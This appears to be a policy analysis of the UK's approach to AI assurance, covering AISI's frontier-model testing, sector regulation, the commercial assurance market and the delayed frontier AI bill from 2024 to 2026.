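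OpenAI decided whether to release Astra, and to whom. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* noted in the month of the release that the UK had no comprehensive AI law. In his October speech, Narayan told developers not to release systems whose risks they couldn't adequately control, and said the government would legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that his plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

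The government has since begun to talk about criteria. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published around the start of December 2026, lists four guardrails that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree on. One is that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks. AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The standards could eventually supply the missing limits, though it is unclear from the announcement whether they will include numbers.

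The table sets out the answers for the three systems.

| System | Document | Technique | Standard | Who does the work | What the buyer or the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that sifts job applications | February 2024 guidance | Bias audit | Several on method; none with an acceptable ratio | Outside auditor | The employer gets findings and recommended fixes; applicants may get nothing |
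| Customer-service assistant on a foreign model | February 2024 guidance and 2025 roadmap | Impact assessment, compliance audit and performance testing of the assistant | UK GDPR for personal data and ISO/IEC 42001 for management; none for the model's behaviour | The company and a commercial assessor, with the developer's own tests for the model | The company gets a report on one version of the assistant; customers may get nothing |
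| GPT-6 Astra | Frontier box of 2024 and innovation section of 2025 | None in the documents; AISI uses its own simulations | None | OpenAI, Irregular and AISI | Published rates and warnings, with no verdict on whether they are acceptable |

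## Arguments for and against dividing the work this way

An employer who wants a recruitment tool checked has far more guidance than a buyer of GPT-6 Astra, because ministers gradually chose to leave frontier risks to AISI and everyday uses to sector regulators and the assurance market. There are good reasons for that choice, but they support giving frontier work to AISI more strongly than they support keeping commercial assessors out of it.

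### Why the division makes sense

Most harm from AI depends on where people use it. If a language model gets a drug dose wrong, the medicines regulator can judge how serious the error is, but AISI can't. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with people from industry, universities and civil society, endorses the sector approach on these grounds. It adds that safety is not a property of a model in isolation, because many risks depend on the product around the model, who uses it and why.

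The argument is convincing for bias and bad medical advice but weaker for weapons. A model that can help someone make a pathogen more dangerous has that ability whether it is in a homework app or a hospital system, and the setting mainly affects how hard the ability is to access. The Tony Blair Institute accepted this and treated the public-safety risks of highly capable general-purpose systems as a critical gap in the sector approach. The institute's point about products also counts against relying on AISI alone, since tests before release can't show what happens once millions of people use a model. It therefore also wanted monitoring and incident reporting after release.

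Small firms need guidance short enough to read in full. DSIT abandoned its AI Management Essentials questionnaire after respondents found that it tried to serve too many kinds of organisation. Questions about nerve agents would not have helped a travel company that buys a chatbot. For similar reasons, the Tony Blair Institute wanted a first frontier law to exempt developers with few resources. But a small firm can benefit from tests for such risks without running them itself. One line telling it to ask its supplier which version of the model outsiders had tested, and for what, would barely lengthen the February 2024 guidance.

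The best reason for a separate route is that tests for weapons-related abilities can draw on classified knowledge. Developers also seem more willing to trust a state body. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, AISI was the only non-American organisation with access to judge the safety of Claude Mythos when Anthropic withheld it from general release.

Testing can be kept secret without the state doing all of it, though. Commercial firms already do some of this work under contract. The Social Market Foundation noted in 2024 that Deloitte had bought Gryphon Scientific, which had tested models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks on behalf of OpenAI and Anthropic. Secrecy rules out a public catalogue of methods like the portfolio, but vetted contractors could work under restrictions like those used in defence.

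### AISI depends on consent

In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies (IBTimes UK, *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*). The following month the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the interruption lasted 17 days. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported on 12 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request.

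The interruption did limited damage because AISI had already tested GPT-6 Astra and could publish its findings in the meantime. But Google announced Gemini 4 Argon during the interruption, and Narayan could not say until 12 October that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Argon. A longer interruption would have left Britain without an official assessment of the newest American models, and no other British body was ready to take over.

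Moving the work from government to the market wouldn't solve the access problem. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, a summary of a parliamentary report from November 2026, notes evidence that independent evaluators also lack guaranteed access. A law could help both government and independent evaluators, but it would have limits because firms based in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) acknowledges. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer that cared little about the British market could refuse and leave.

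### Buyers and models below the frontier

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models to inform governments, so buyers can seldom use its results to answer their own questions. AISI has a reasonable defence, because it judged the science too young for independent evaluations to work as certificates and thought their value lay in checking companies' claims and encouraging them to do better on safety. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, AISI wrote in a letter to the prime minister, which he cited on 30 November 2026, that current safety techniques "have significant limitations" and that it knew of no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems. Given this opinion, AISI would be wrong to issue a mark of approval.

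AISI could still help buyers by publishing a list of the models it has tested, with the version, the date and the risks it examined. A bank could then check whether AISI had tested its supplier's model for hacking risks. Developers might object to being listed, and AISI needs their goodwill to get early access to models, so that arrangement probably limits what it can tell customers.

General-purpose models below the frontier are a harder problem. AISI may test one that newer models have overtaken, but nobody is required to. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was particularly concerned about open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run a copy. These models are cheap and easy to adopt, and developers can't recall them. A British firm that builds on one may have no supplier to question, no AISI test results and no assurance document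 with guidance on what to ask.

One reply is that AISI has limited staff and should spend their time on the models most likely to be dangerous. An older model usually adds little to what a criminal could get from a newer one if both have similar safeguards. But a newer model behind a company's filters may be less useful to an attacker than an older one with no filters, so the gap matters most for capable open-weight models a generation or so behind the leading ones.

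### What the market has reason to build

In 2024, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology described assurance as a way of "unlocking widespread adoption" of AI. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reports that the consortium launched in June 2026 has a similar aim, economic growth through responsible adoption. Adopters mostly pay to check their own products, not what strangers could do with the underlying model, so the assurance market could meet these aims and grow to billions of pounds while including very few tests for dangerous capabilities.

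Some firms do sell safety tests to frontier developers. Irregular's work on GPT-6 Astra is an example. Government contracts are another source of income. Accenture bought Faculty AI for about $1 billion in January 2026, according to *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, a post by the blogger tomsmilton. Faculty had worked on projects with AISI, but it also sold other services, so it isn't clear how much of the price had anything to do with safety testing. There are few frontier developers, and they choose the assessor, set the scope and may control what the public learns.

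Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should anchor the domestic assurance market. Other national institutes and independent evaluators already use its free evaluation software, Inspect, which could become a common standard that lowers costs for new firms. AISI could also help write the requirements for checks on AI in critical national infrastructure, where the government may want British assessors. UKAS would then accredit firms that met those requirements.

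This would give frontier assessors a buyer other than the developer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that it would also take AISI beyond its remit, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff. NPL already has a contract to help industry validate assurance products, so ministers would have to decide which body does what. The economic case also needs care, because Cavanaugh and Camilleri give 2030 as the date for the government's forecast of nearly £20 billion, while the roadmap gave 2035.

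### The July 2024 proposals and the £11 million fund

Jam Kraprayoon and Bill Anderson-Samways of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy made the most detailed case for using public money to connect the two routes. The Social Market Foundation and the UK Day One Project published it in July 2024, as the new government took office. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways argued that private investors would hold back because they didn't know what the law would require or which tools customers would want, and because current demand was too weak to justify the research.

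They proposed a different remedy for each. A group of officials, including some from AISI, would name priority technologies. AISI would spend £10 million of its budget on seed grants for tools too immature to sell, and DSIT would put £50 million into payments that firms receive only after reaching a stated technical goal. One example was a £10 million prize for techniques that let an outside auditor prove something about a model, such as that its developer had installed certain safeguards, without seeing confidential data. As a precedent they cited a NASA competition for lunar landers, which paid out $2 million and attracted another $20 million in investment.

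To address legal uncertainty, Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways proposed a three-year path to mandatory standards, which would have ended in about mid-2027. The standards would build on the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a set of voluntary practices for frontier companies. These include evaluating and red teaming models, reporting to government, protecting model parameters from theft, and committing in advance to add safeguards as capabilities grow. The standards would apply only where risks were significant. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways expected them to create customers for assurance, as emissions limits had for cleaner technology.

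| | July 2024 proposals | Fund announced in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Public money | £10 million in grants and £50 million in payments for results | £11 million |
| Purpose | Early-stage tools for alignment, security, auditing, risk management and authentication | Assurance of "highly capable AI" |
| AISI's part | Helps set priorities and pays for the grants | None stated |
| Link to binding rules | Three-year path to mandatory standards | None |

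The fund is less than a fifth of the sum proposed, and the contract with NPL may use up most of it. The whole fund would also cover only about two months of AISI's budget. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American institute's budget at about $10 million a year, one-eighth of AISI's, which implies roughly £60 million a year for AISI.

The 2024 plan also had weaknesses. Its market forecast came from Juniper Ventures, which projected that worldwide sales would rise from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. Sales would have to more than double every year to reach that figure. Taking £10 million from AISI would have reduced its testing or other work. Payment for results also requires a clear definition of the result. For example, paying a firm for finding no dangerous capability would reward careless testing. DSIT could avoid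 this problem by having a developer hide an ability in a model and paying the firms that find it, but that would show only that they can find the kinds of abilities somebody thought to hide.

Even so, the proposals addressed the right problem. They would have funded tools that adopters don't ask for, then used the law to create demand for them. The government has funded such tools on a small scale but has not used the law to create demand.

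### The promised law, 2024 to 2026

Ministers have been promising rules for frontier developers since before most of the current assurance plans existed.

- **July 2024:** in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for a session of Parliament, the new Labour government says it will seek "appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models.
- **End of 2024:** a draft bill is due, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*, but none appears.
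- **June 2025:** Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, a Romanian news report, describes a delay to a narrow bill that would have made companies submit models to AISI for testing. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, now wants a "comprehensive" bill that also covers copyright.
- **March 2026:** there is still no bill, and a consultation expected the previous autumn has not opened.
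- **September 2026:** the government, led since July by Andy Burnham, rejects a legal power to shut down a dangerous model, and Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for an AI bill.
- **October 2026:** Narayan announces plans to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with serious AI incidents.
- **November 2026:** the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session.

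The bill was delayed because ministers wanted to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment, according to Mediafax. They also kept changing its purpose, from a narrow duty to submit models for testing to a wider law that would settle a dispute with the creative industries. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that in October 2026 the government was still struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

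The argument for waiting was stronger in 2024, when the Tony Blair Institute wrote that frontier systems posed limited cyber and biological risks and didn't yet justify a restrictive approach on those grounds. AISI's results on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra have since removed much of the support for that view, at least on hacking. The government now relies on a different argument. When it rejected the "kill switch" in September, a spokesperson said that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026). That is a fair objection to a shutdown power, but it is less persuasive against a duty to have safety claims checked, which could at least protect the British organisations that buy the models.

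The Ada Lovelace Institute has consistently pressed for firmer commitments. Its director, Gaia Marcus, warned that a policy of "wait and see" inevitably turns into "whack-a-mole", according to Computer Weekly. Nuala Polo, who leads its work on UK policy, told ITPro in October that the planned incident reporting requirements might apply only to the "victims", meaning operators of essential services, and not to AI companies. The public also appears to want firmer commitments. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, 88% of British respondents thought the government should be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk.

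A private member's bill, which an MP introduces without government backing, would go furthest by banning artificial superintelligence. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in September. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that the bill's definition depends on whether a system could seriously damage national security by overcoming human authorities. To enforce the ban, somebody would have to test for those abilities and decide how much was too much, which would require criteria that the assurance documents lack. Such bills rarely become law, and the article describes this one as unlikely to progress.

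On 30 November Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI alongside his four proposed guardrails. Khan (2026) pointed out the next day, in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, that Burnham had not committed to new domestic laws.

### How binding rules would change demand

Whether a law would create work for assurance firms depends on who it appoints to check the models. The narrow bill of 2024 and 2025 would have sent models to AISI, so commercial assessors would have gained little. The Tony Blair Institute had advised against that design. It thought AISI should develop the standards and leave many of the evaluations to an assurance market, which the government could start by promising to buy services that met its requirements.

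If Narayan's amendments required operators of essential services to report serious AI incidents and near misses, the operators would want software to detect them and specialists to investigate them. That would be useful business for existing security firms, but it wouldn't make anyone test a model for dangerous capabilities before release.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposes the change that would matter most to frontier assessors: a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent verification of a developer's safety claims and delay or prohibit a release. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give evaluators meaningful access. They would also need a fresh assessment after any material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use, according to the Society for Computers & Law. Developers would therefore buy assessments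 regularly instead of occasionally.

There would still be few customers. If the law covered eight developers and each made three material changes a year (both figures are invented), there would be 24 verifications a year, which could support a handful of specialist firms but not 524 suppliers. However, each job would be large, and the tools might later become cheap enough for ordinary buyers.

A law would also have to set the criteria for assessment. The committee heard that companies currently apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. It wants ministers to decide which risks society should accept, AISI to provide evidence, and the regulator to enforce the decision. The assessor would then have criteria that the developer hadn't written. Without them, compulsory verification could confirm only that a company had followed its own policy.

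If developers choose and pay their own assessors, the assessors have a reason to be lenient, as credit rating agencies did before 2008. A regulator could reduce the problem by assigning assessors or rechecking a sample of their work. Some developers may accept independent scrutiny in principle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, included testing, auditing and independent evaluators in the principles for legislation he set out in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. This doesn't show whether developers would accept an assessor they hadn't picked.

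California may be the first to require companies by law to buy frontier assurance. On 18 November, the day the committee published its report, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would require independent safety testing through training, development and deployment. The state has already passed laws on independent verification organisations and on a register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters there, and British firms could compete for the assurance work if the state accepts assessors from abroad.
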